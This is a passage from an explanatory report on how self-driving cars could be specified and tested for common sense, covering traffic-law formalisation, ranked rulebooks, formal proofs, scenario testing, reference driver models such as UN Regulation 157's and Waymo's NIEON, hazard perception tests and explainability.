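Engineers at the German Aerospace Center, led by Lukas Westhofen, formalised a substantial part of the German road traffic act. They describe the work in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). The central difficulty, which they call the "congruence problem", was ensuring that a rule has the same meaning in the system as it does in law. For example, a system that checks its distance from every "vehicle" but leaves horse-drawn carriages out of that category could comply with its own version of the rule while breaking the legal one.

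Two companies, Motional and Kontrol, tested how far engineers agree on such translations by separately formalising the same two Nevada traffic rules. Their versions of the turn-signal rule differed, even though the rule gives specific distances. It requires drivers to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and for at least 300 feet elsewhere. Kontrol's engineers kept closely to the text, while Motional's also tried to capture the rule's purpose and added a maximum distance. A signal left on for half a mile could therefore pass Kontrol's version and fail Motional's. The rule also makes no allowance for a driver who joins a road 80 feet before her next turn, and so can't signal along it for 100 feet.

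The rule on giving way was harder to formalise because it doesn't define what counts as giving way. An engineer could keep the vehicle out of the whole junction until the other car has left, or only out of the area where their paths cross. Under the first version, the vehicle might wait for a car that was never going to come near it.

Even a perfect translation of traffic law wouldn't define good driving. Some rules depend on a standard they don't define. Nevada, for example, requires a driver to give way until she can proceed with "reasonable safety". RSS could supply such a standard, but it makes its own assumptions. Rules can also conflict, and the law rarely states which takes priority. When a driver meets a fallen branch beside a solid white line, one rule forbids her to cross the line and another forbids her to obstruct traffic.

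### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to write down such priorities, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A "rulebook" is a set of rules in order of importance. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it.

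One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. The vehicle therefore never needs to find an outcome that breaks no rules. If a car is about to hit an obstacle and can't stop, it can swerve across a double solid line, as long as the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

One of their examples is an obstacle in the lane, which could be a parked van. The vehicle has four possible paths:

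| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes |
| C: cross the line | no | yes | no |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | no | yes | no |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, which makes A the worst choice. A rule in favour of short paths ranks lowest, so C beats D. If keeping to the lane ranks above leaving enough room, the vehicle chooses B, and if leaving room ranks higher, it chooses C. Censi and colleagues ran both rulebooks on a test car's planning software, and the car stayed in its lane with the first and crossed the line with the second.

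A rulebook could express the disagreement in Acle about road markings quite precisely. If a branch blocks the whole lane, path B is unavailable, and the vehicle can only wait or cross the line. Drivers there put making progress above obeying the marking, while non-drivers put the marking first. A rulebook wouldn't show who is right, but it would at least narrow the disagreement to the order of two rules, and a decision on that order would apply to every vehicle that uses the rulebook.

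A strict ranking can produce behaviour that most drivers would think silly. Suppose the vehicle should leave one metre between itself and the van, and can leave 99 centimetres without crossing the line. If clearance ranks higher, the vehicle will cross the line to gain the last centimetre. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting engineers give two rules equal rank and add their weighted scores. Somebody then has to decide how many centimetres of clearance justify crossing a line.

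Some rankings are also moral decisions. In another experiment, the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car couldn't stop in time, even at the maximum braking the experimenters allowed. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. The second rulebook puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing the force of the impact. That choice is hard to call common sense, though some lawyers might defend it.

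Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. The 200 would include rare ones, such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open for discussion. If there are eleven other groups, they form 55 pairs to compare and can be ranked in nearly 40 million ways. Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to decide the rest. People's choices between alternative drives, like those that Helou and colleagues collected, could provide some of the evidence for setting these priorities.

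Researchers are still developing this approach. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes work that extends earlier methods for finding the "least violating" plan by systematically relaxing lower-priority rules when a vehicle can't obey every rule.

### Common sense as defaults and exceptions

Ranked rules help when rules conflict. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) tried to program common-sense reasoning itself. Ordinary logic is awkward for this because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, whereas people often change their minds. Someone told that Tweety is a bird will assume that it flies, then drop the assumption on learning that it's a penguin. *AUTO-DISCERN* therefore uses answer set programming, in which a default rule applies unless there is evidence of an exception.

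In their program, moving to the left lane is by default an option if there is an obstacle ahead that the car can't drive over but can steer round. An exception rules this out if the left lane isn't clear. Another default deals with a well-known weakness of image recognition, where a small piece of tape can make a system read a 35 mph sign as 85. The program uses either the speed on the sign or a reasonable speed for the surroundings, whichever is lower, as a human driver probably would on seeing an 85 mph sign in the middle of a town.

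The flood fits this pattern. By default, the vehicle follows a road that its map shows as open, unless water of unknown depth covers it. Programmers can add an exception for fallen cables later without rewriting the rest, but until they do, the vehicle drives on. A person who has never seen a cable on the road can still work out that it might be live, because she knows something about electricity. To do the same, the program would need a great deal of general knowledge in addition to rules about lanes and signs. Kothawade and colleagues catalogued 35 driving rules and argue that people don't use many more. That may be true of ordinary traffic, but not of hazards like the cable.

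They tested the program on their own scenarios and on images from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from real roads. For 24 of these images, they report average decision times ranging from about 0.1 seconds in campus scenes to 0.4 in city scenes, with a maximum of 0.9. They don't report how often the decisions were right, although they say the program decided correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed. They planned to take one picture a second and spend up to a second analysing it and choosing an action. If a child ran out just after one picture, almost two seconds could pass before the car reacted, and at 20 metres per second it would travel nearly 40 metres. They used a laptop processor, and a faster computer would shorten the delay.

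People labelled the objects in the KITTI images by hand, so the test shows what the program does when it has a correct description of the scene. Kothawade and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, claiming only that decisions will be right if the rules and the input are right. This condition matters because of how the program handles exceptions. In one example, it concludes that the left lane is clear because it has no evidence otherwise. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the program will have no evidence of her either, and will produce a valid proof that the car may move into her lane. One rule cross-checks the camera by letting a distance sensor overrule it, but that helps only if the sensor detects her.

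### What a proof settles

For a stated property, a formal proof gives a more repeatable verdict than any panel. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the RSS rule for following another car in KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and anyone who reruns the proof will get the same answer. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, including all the untested ones.

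Proving that a vehicle follows its rules helps only if the rules are right. A vehicle proved to satisfy the formula for Rule 171 at all times could still roll through stop signs. Engineers could also prove that a planner always follows its rulebook, even one that ranks blame above the force of an impact. People have to find these faults by looking at what the vehicle would do in particular cases and noticing that it seems wrong, so formal methods still rely on people to recognise good judgement.

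*Slow Down, Move Over* also reduces the gap between the model and a working system by generating executable code from the model in a way that preserves the proof. It derives monitors from the model to measure how well simulated cars agree with it. A manufacturer could similarly use monitors on the road to record each time a car ahead braked harder than the proof allows for.

Errors in perception are harder to deal with, though the inequalities can account for some of them. Suppose a vehicle measures the speed of the car in front as 21 metres per second when it is actually 20. It will calculate that car's stopping distance as 27.6 metres instead of 25, and will follow 2.6 metres too closely. If engineers know the largest likely error, they can add a margin to cover it.

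No margin helps if the vehicle doesn't detect an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system missed a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would miss one at the same time only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then check each system on a realistic amount of recorded data. But heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a laser scanner at the same time, and both systems may lack the training to recognise a sagging power cable.

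For the flooded road, engineers could therefore prove that a vehicle never enters standing water unless it has established that the water is shallow enough. The proof would cover only floods that the vehicle recognises, so a vehicle that mistook brown water for wet tarmac could still drive in.

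## Scenario tests and model drivers

In a scenario test, a tester puts a vehicle into a specified traffic situation and compares the result with a pass mark set in advance. For example, the tester can put the vehicle in front of a flood to see whether it mistakes brown water for wet tarmac. For common sense and intuition, it is hard to choose the pass mark, and harder to know what a pass shows about situations outside the test.

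### How testers build a scenario

To test how a vehicle handles a "cut-in", where a slower car in the next lane suddenly moves in front of it, a tester first describes the situation in words and then lists what can vary. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. For a cut-in, its list includes the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them and how fast the other car moves sideways. Testers can add conditions such as lighting and road grip. The tester gives each quantity a range, picks values within it, and states what counts as a pass, such as avoiding a collision.

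Five quantities with ten values each make 100,000 versions of one cut-in. At ten minutes per run, a test track working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to run them all. Testers therefore run most versions in simulation, where crashes are also harmless. A simulation can model the brakes or the sensors incorrectly, so testers repeat some versions on a track with the real vehicle and a soft dummy car. Tests on public roads add real drivers whose behavior is unscripted, but testers can't produce a cut-in on demand there.

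Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer must also demonstrate its approach to safety in an audit, particularly for conditions that the track and road tests do not cover. The approval authority verifies the manufacturer's documents with spot checks and its own tests. European Union rules on fully automated vehicles likewise supplement tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex.

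The values have to be realistic as well as varied. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) requires that vehicles in a scenario never accelerate or brake harder than real ones could, since unrealistic scenarios can distort the results. If a simulated car appears sideways across the lane five metres ahead of a vehicle doing 60 mph, a crash is not evidence of poor judgement by the vehicle.

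Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, point out that simulated tests mostly measure collision avoidance and lack a way to evaluate driving behaviour as a whole. A vehicle that waits five minutes behind a parked van would pass a test based only on collision avoidance, as would one that frightens a cyclist without hitting her.

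### A proposal for common-sense tests

De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, proposed testing common sense directly. They note that society presumes, "rightly or wrongly", that a person who passes a driving test has the common sense to behave well in new situations. Society doesn't presume this of automated vehicles, and the researchers think it probably shouldn't. A vehicle hasn't had a learner's years of everyday experience, so its common sense has to be part of the test.

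De Freitas and colleagues start from "driverless dilemmas", which philosophers adapted from the trolley problem. In a typical one, a car with failed brakes must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The researchers find these dilemmas of limited use to engineers and lawyers, but they keep the idea that a choice in an awkward situation can reveal how a driver makes decisions. They propose changing the premises substantially and including the resulting tests when checking whether a vehicle follows the rules of the road.

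A test of this kind might use a narrow street with a parked van, a cyclist coming the other way and a child's scooter lying on the pavement. The vehicle has many options, no outcome is certain, and probably nobody will get hurt. The tester can record whether the vehicle waits for the cyclist, how much room it leaves and whether it slows down near the scooter.

De Freitas and colleagues look for six qualities in the vehicle's behaviour. For example, it should treat situations that seem alike in the same way, feel physically and psychologically smooth, and fit into an understandable story of cause and effect. They suggest a hierarchy of preferences, such as safety first, road rules second and traffic flow third, along with some sense of when to break a rule and by how much, rather than assuming that every situation has one right answer. This resembles the rulebooks of the previous section,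 which Censi also helped to develop. De Freitas and colleagues see testing as a continuing process rather than a single event.

Treating like situations alike may be the easiest of these qualities to verify, because the tester doesn't need to know how the vehicle should behave. She can run the same scene with a white van and then a blue one, and fail the vehicle if it waits behind one and squeezes past the other. But somebody has to decide which situations are alike, because a sensible driver would treat an ambulance with its back doors open differently from a van.

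The other qualities have no pass criterion yet. The proposal is deliberately high-level and leaves regulators to decide how smooth the driving must be, who ranks the preferences, and how many scenes a vehicle must pass before anyone trusts it in a new one. Fortune (2024) reports that Henry Liu of the University of Michigan wants a more modest driver's test for automated vehicles, which would check, among other things, that they halt at stop signs and yield to a small pedestrian crossing the road. The test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, but he acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also treats behaviour as something to assess in addition to traditional functional safety.

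### The competent and careful driver as a calculation

Regulation No. 157 forbids a system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, a tester can run a scenario with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how a competent and careful human would respond. The vehicle must avoid any collision that the model avoids, and a scenario in which the model crashes counts as unpreventable. The pass mark then comes from a calculation that anyone can repeat, so nobody has to judge whether the driving was reasonable.

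The regulation offers two such models as guidance, for cut-ins and for two other motorway situations: the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Both models can only brake, not steer. "Performance model 1", often called the competent and careful driver model, has these values for a cut-in:

| Part of the response | Value |
|---|---|
| The model notices the other car once its centre is this far from the middle of its lane | 0.375 m |
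| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time for braking to build up | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |
| The model sees a danger only if the time to collision is below | 2 s |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and a car in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, moves over at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The second car is 18 metres ahead when its centre passes the 0.375-metre mark.

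1. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so it shrinks by 11.5 metres, to 6.5. The time to collision is now 0.65 seconds, so the model brakes.
2. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres, to 1.0, and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second.
3. At full braking, the model needs another 3.9 metres to match the other car's speed, but it has only 1.0, so it hits the car at a closing speed of about 6.7 metres per second.

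Model 1 needs about 21 metres, so this cut-in is unpreventable, whereas one that began with a gap of 25 metres would be preventable. Suppose a human driver sees the other car's front wheels turn and starts braking half a second before model 1 would. That saves her 5 metres, so she needs only 16 and avoids the crash with 2 metres to spare. An automated car that hit the other vehicle here wouldn't fail under model 1, although a driver with a little intuition would have avoided the crash. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some of the collisions that count as unpreventable for people, but model 1 doesn't require this.

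### The fuzzy safety model

"Performance model 2", the fuzzy safety model, is meant to include anticipation. It can brake before a conflict is certain, and it brakes harder as the danger grows. "Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true.

The fuzzy model first checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. If *s* is the sideways distance between the cars, *w* the other car's sideways speed, *x* the gap ahead, *L* the combined length of the cars, and *v* and *u* the speeds of the automated car and the other car, the model sees a possible conflict when

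*s* / *w* < (*x* + *L*) / (*v* − *u*) + 0.1.

The left side is the time until the other car reaches the automated car's path, and the right side is the time until the automated car is completely past it, plus a tenth of a second.

If there is a possible conflict, the fuzzy model rates how safe the gap is. It calculates a safe distance from gentle braking at 4 m/s² and a shorter, unsafe distance from firm braking at 6 m/s², much like the safe-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. At the speeds in the example, a gap above about 110 metres is safe and one below about 71 metres is fully unsafe. Between those distances, braking increases steadily from zero to 4 m/s² as the gap shrinks. A separate measure of imminent danger can raise it to 6 m/s².

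If the cars in the example are 1.7 metres apart sideways and the other car moves over from the middle of its lane, the fuzzy model begins braking 0.75 seconds after the sideways movement starts, about 0.8 seconds before model 1. Even if it braked at 4 m/s², it would narrowly avoid the collision. The same cut-in is therefore preventable under one of the regulation's models but not the other, and the regulation allows testers to take guidance from either.

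Because the fuzzy model brakes early, it also produces false alarms. For example, if both cars are 4.5 metres long and the other car is 60 metres ahead, drifting sideways at 25 centimetres per second, the other car would reach the automated car's path in 6.8 seconds, and the automated car would be past it in 6.9. The model therefore detects a conflict, and because 60 metres is below the unsafe distance, it brakes at 4 m/s². A person would probably assume that the other driver was wandering within her lane, and wait to see.

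### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. The modelled driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways and responds when they don't. If a car that has been steady in its lane suddenly swerves, the driver is very surprised and responds quickly. The driver takes longer to respond if the car drifts over slowly, because the evidence builds up more gradually.

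*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), a company study, describes how Waymo turns this into a pass mark. Engineers fit a straight line to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising evidence takes to build up. If *a* were 0.3 seconds and *b* were 0.5 (figures chosen only for illustration), a swerve with a ramp-up of half a second would get a response in 0.55 seconds, and a drift with a ramp-up of two seconds would get one in 1.3 seconds. Waymo compares its vehicle with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury, in scenarios where somebody else starts the conflict.

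Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, which is roughly like comparing its vehicle with a quicker group of human drivers. It uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its vehicle has to match a driver who reacts faster when they are at risk. This is sensible, but Waymo sets the values itself. If it raised *a* by 0.2 seconds, the gap would close by another two metres before the reference driver reacted, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and a vehicle that had failed could then pass.

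Waymo has used similar models to simulate what other drivers would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. For instance, if the automated car would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crossing, engineers need to know whether the driver behind would have braked in time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), another company study, reports that Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions. The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun them. Research on the subject is still closely tied to the company. Four Waymo employees co-wrote *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), and Waymo paid for part of the research at Delft University of Technology.

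### How much intuition the models contain

Model 1 responds only to the other car's position and contains almost nothing that could be called intuition. The fuzzy model also uses the car's speed and direction, so it can act before the car reaches the lane marking. But its predictions are based on the car keeping its current speed and direction. It does not use an indicator light, a driver checking her mirror or a slow lorry that gives her a reason to pull out.

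NIEON comes closer because its response depends on what the driver expected. In principle, a driver who has seen a pedestrian glance at the traffic expects him to step out, and is ready when he does. But someone would have to decide what a glance implies and build that expectation into the model. And Waymo's test measures how quickly the driver responds once a conflict has begun, so it doesn't cover slowing down earlier, when the pedestrian glances at the traffic.

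The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests reading "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as excellent driving ability. It adds that a driver who is too careful undermines mobility. A reference model therefore has to avoid both false alarms and late reactions, and the only way to check that balance is to compare the model with people.

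### Testing the model drivers

Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, ran both UN models on motorway traffic recorded by a drone. In many cases, the fuzzy model braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. But this was everyday driving, and the models are meant for judging what a good driver could do in an emergency.

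*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests model drivers on real near-crashes. The data came from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove for up to two years with cameras and radar in their cars. A search found 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of these events and kept 51, leaving out, for example, those in which the driver steered instead of braking or annotators had marked the driver as distracted. Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of the 51 in enough detail for the test.

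For each event, they worked out the other car's path from the video. They then removed the human driver's braking, kept her car at a constant speed from the moment she had begun to brake, and used each model to determine when the car braked instead. They also ran every event with no braking, and the cars crashed in 24 events and missed each other in the other 14.

| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Fuzzy model |
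|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 events. All three of its crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is the same however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, and by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

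The 63% in the table is the best evidence here of intuition, or at least of anticipation. Most of these ordinary drivers started to slow down before the other car touched the lane marking. Olleja and colleagues can't tell which cues the drivers used, and some may have braked for another reason, since the reconstruction left out the rest of the traffic.

The comparison of crashes favors the human drivers. The events are all near-crashes, so by definition the humans avoided a collision in every one, whereas a model could still crash. Olleja and colleagues reply that crashes made up under 0.5% of the original events, so leaving them out can't have changed much. Three crashes in the 24 events that needed a response is a rate of 12.5%, but with so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The evidence for the delay is stronger, because it appears in most of the events and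 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Two-thirds of the volunteers driving in these events were under 35, and a third were under 25. Olleja and colleagues think the group was about average or slightly less safe. If so, a careful and competent driver would usually have braked earlier than they did, which makes model 1 look even worse. Swedish public agencies and industry partners funded the study, and Volvo Cars paid for part of Markkula's work.

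If a regulator relies on model 1, a vehicle could pass the test and still crash where ordinary people wouldn't. A standard based on the fuzzy model may be stricter than any human could meet, and a manufacturer that copied the model's behaviour would sell cars that brake for no visible reason, endangering the drivers behind them. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car enters the lane, and checking any new model against crashes and near-crashes as well as ordinary driving.

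Training a driver model on human data doesn't guarantee that it will drive like a human. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model meant to help automated cars predict what nearby vehicles will do. After being trained on each of 3,279 human lane changes, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases under the same conditions. No regulator uses this model as a benchmark, but the result is a good reason to test the models regulators do use.

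### The hazard perception test

Learner drivers in Britain already take a test of something close to intuition. Since 2002, they have had to pass a hazard perception test on a computer. A candidate for a car licence watches 14 video clips, filmed or animated from the driver's seat, and clicks when she sees a "developing hazard", something that would make her change speed or direction. A parked car, for example, becomes a developing hazard when it starts to pull out. She scores five points for clicking as the hazard begins to develop, and fewer the longer she waits, down to zero. There are 15 hazards, worth 75 points in total, and the pass mark is 44.

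This test meets three of the conditions for a verifiable requirement. A click is observable, the pass mark is public, and the computer gives the same score to all candidates who click at the same moments. The right answers come from the clips, as they would with recordings of pedestrians.

The test predicts crashes, but only modestly. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) followed new drivers in Queensland, Australia, which has a similar test. Over the next year, drivers who had failed were 25% more likely than those who had passed to have a crash while driving (other than when parking or reversing), after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. The margin of error ran from 6% to 48%. If 40 in 1,000 drivers who pass have such a crash in a year, about 50 in 1,000 who fail will. The test is useful for deciding who should practise more, but it can't identify which drivers will crash.

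A tester could adapt the test for automated vehicles by feeding them simulated sensor data and scoring them on when they begin to slow. The adapted test would have to penalise false alarms more heavily. Learners lose nothing for a few extra clicks, although they score zero for a clip if they click continuously or in a pattern. But a vehicle that slows whenever anyone looks round would annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind.

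The Queensland result also wouldn't apply to automated vehicles. People who respond quickly to video clips tend to have other traits that make them safe drivers, perhaps including experience and attention. A vehicle could get a perfect score because its engineers trained it on thousands of similar clips, and still handle roundabouts badly. Somebody would have to show separately that vehicles with better scores crash less.

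### What 3,000 passes show

Suppose a vehicle passes all 3,000 scenarios that a tester has drawn independently and at random from a large collection. If its true failure rate in that collection is *p*, the chance of 3,000 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the vehicle would fail fewer than about 1 in 1,000 scenarios from the same collection.

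A failure rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 met one such situation a day, the fleet could fail about once a day. As with accident-free hours, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million passes without a failure.

The scenarios also have to be independent. A tester might take 30 situations and make 100 versions of each by changing the speeds slightly. In the worst case, a vehicle that passes one version passes all 100, so she effectively has only 30 test results and her bound is about 1 in 10.

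Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to situations drawn the way the tests were. If one scenario in 100,000 in the collection has a power cable across the road, there is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 tests will include one. A vehicle could fail at every cable and still have a low overall failure rate, and the bound would be correct because cables are so rare. But if the collection has no cables at all, the calculation gives no information about them, however many tests the vehicle passes, which is a serious gap in a test of common sense.

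*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives two reasons to be cautious about getting round this by using only very hard scenarios. Many methods for finding critical scenarios ignore what the vehicle can physically do, so they produce cases that no control system could handle, which leads to unjustified failures. They also assume that a vehicle that passes a critical test will pass less critical ones. That holds only if the vehicle chooses consistently between manoeuvres, and automated vehicles often don't. A vehicle might brake correctly when a car cuts in at 15 metres, but change lanes and hit something else when a car cuts in at 25 metres.

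### Hidden tests, generated scenarios and monitoring

Manufacturers can tune their vehicles to any test they have seen. The European Commission's software for the fuzzy model is openly available, which helps repeatability, but a manufacturer could build the same code into its car and match the benchmark perfectly in three motorway situations. A pass would then be little evidence of the car's judgement in other situations.

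Regulators can hide the test scenarios from manufacturers. Mcity (2020), the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, proposed selecting cases that resemble conditions in the places where a vehicle will operate, with the option of giving different manufacturers different cases of equal difficulty. This makes it harder to prepare for a particular case, but someone has to establish that the different cases are equally hard.

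Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't help if manufacturers can keep trying. A vehicle that fails 1 scenario in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If a company submits 20 versions of its software, each with that same failure rate and each tested on a fresh set of scenarios, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. A regulator would have to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark each time. The people who write hidden tests also have blind spots, so a hidden list may leave out the power cable just as a published one does.

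Testers can draw scenarios from recordings instead of writing them by hand. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method for choosing a fairly small number of cases from a large database of human driving, so that they represent both everyday situations and rare, dangerous ones. A small sample would miss rare events unless they were deliberately overrepresented, and the tester then has to correct the failure rate for this. Suppose half the test scenarios are rare events that make up 1% of real situations, and the vehicle fails 2% of the rare events and none of the others. It would fail 1% of the test scenarios but only 0.02% of real situations. The method can select only from situations that the drivers in the database encountered.

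Computers can also invent scenarios. A "world model" is a neural network that takes a short clip of driving and generates possible continuations. This could in principle produce thousands of floods and fallen cables, but current models generate too few collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested world models on clips from real accidents. Two existing ones, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the continuations, even when one was imminent. A tester who relied on them would repeatedly see a dangerous vehicle avoid a crash. The paper's own model generated a collision in 86% of continuations that started half a second before a real one. It also generated one in 8% of continuations of collision-free clips from the same collection, so a tester would have to weed out about 80 false crashes per 1,000 such continuations. For ordinary driving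 footage from another collection, the rate was no more than 1%.

No collection of scenarios is complete, so regulators also need to find out what happens after approval. In April 2026, the international association of car manufacturers proposed a change to Regulation No. 157, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would have to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report the critical ones to the approval authority. The authority would then have 14 days to upload information about any remedial action to a shared database.

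Monitoring can turn the first incident with a fallen cable into a scenario that every later vehicle has to pass, though it can't protect the vehicle in that incident. Regulators can then extend the list of hazards without having to foresee them all. The manufacturer will probably change its software to deal with the cable, and the 3,000 earlier passes will then be results for a version no longer on the road. Rerunning the scenarios in simulation takes little effort, but if the engineers have seen them in the meantime, the tester will need to draw new ones before claiming the same bound.

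## Asking the system to explain its decisions

When a vehicle stops at a flooded road, a tester can see that it stopped, but not whether it responded to the water or to a reflection on it. Knowing the reason would help her predict what the vehicle will do at the next flood. The Department for Transport study in which people asked for common sense and intuition suggested explainability as a way around the measurement problem. Developers might have to provide evidence of how their systems interpret the scene, predict what other road users will do and choose a response. Three months later, the department left explainability out of its draft safety principles.

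### For and against a duty to explain

The Department for Transport gave little reason for the omission. Some respondents to its call for evidence had named "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour that matters for automated vehicles in particular. The department replied that explainability and cyber resilience are "best dealt with elsewhere". It named the document that sets out its approach to cyber resilience, but none for explainability.

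The omission fits the purpose of the principles, because a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without explaining anything. A driver who slows at a pedestrian's glance but can't explain why is still a good driver, and wouldn't fail a driving test for it. The Automated Vehicles Act separately gives regulators powers to demand data and provides for independent investigations. A duty to explain might lead manufacturers to choose a design that produces better explanations over one that drives better.

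However, the minister has to decide on authorisation before there is any incident to investigate. If two vehicles stop at every flood on the test track, but one of them is responding to reflections, their test results are the same even though only the other is fit for the road. Evidence about why a vehicle stops is therefore relevant to authorisation too. Leaving it out of the principles will do little harm if the detailed authorisation rules require it, but the government has yet to consult on those rules.

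The study cited SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (J3237, 2025) as a source of tools that might provide this transparency. J3237 is a set of metrics for how safely an ADS drives, and its published scope doesn't mention explaining decisions. It leaves users to choose the thresholds and doesn't cover how to apply the metrics in practice. SAE does list event reconstruction among the uses. Metrics of this kind could show that a vehicle passed 80 centimetres from a cyclist and braked late, but not whether it had failed to detect her or had expected her to stop. J3237 could make descriptions of driving more consistent, but the study's proposal also needs a way to find out why the system acted as it did.

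### Four things called an explanation

People use "explanation" for several kinds of evidence. Suppose a vehicle slows down for a pedestrian who glances at the traffic:

| Kind of explanation | Example | What a tester could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Logged internal states | a record that the system gave him a 30% chance of stepping out | when the system detected him, and how accurate its predictions are |
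| Explanation computed after the event | a heat map of the camera image that highlights his head | which parts of the image affected the output, if the method is sound |
| Sentence from a language model | "Slowing for a pedestrian" | whether the sentence fits the scene and the manoeuvre |
| Reasoning produced before the action | the same sentence, which the system then uses to calculate its path | also whether a different sentence would have led to a different path |

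Logged predictions are the most promising of these for intuition, because a tester can compare them with what happened. Suppose that on 100 occasions the system gave a pedestrian a 30% chance of stepping out within two seconds. If its predictions are accurate, about 30 should step out, give or take 9 (two standard deviations, or 2√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7)). If 50 do, the system is underestimating the danger. The tester also has to check that the system gives higher chances to the pedestrians who step out than to those who don't. Otherwise, in the earlier example where 50 of the 200 pedestrians who glanced stepped out, a system could pass the first check by giving all 200 a 25% chance.

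If a single trained network turns camera images into a path, it may contain no number to log for "the chance that this man steps out". Engineers can still compute an explanation afterwards, often a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, but a convincing map can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned connections with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same map.

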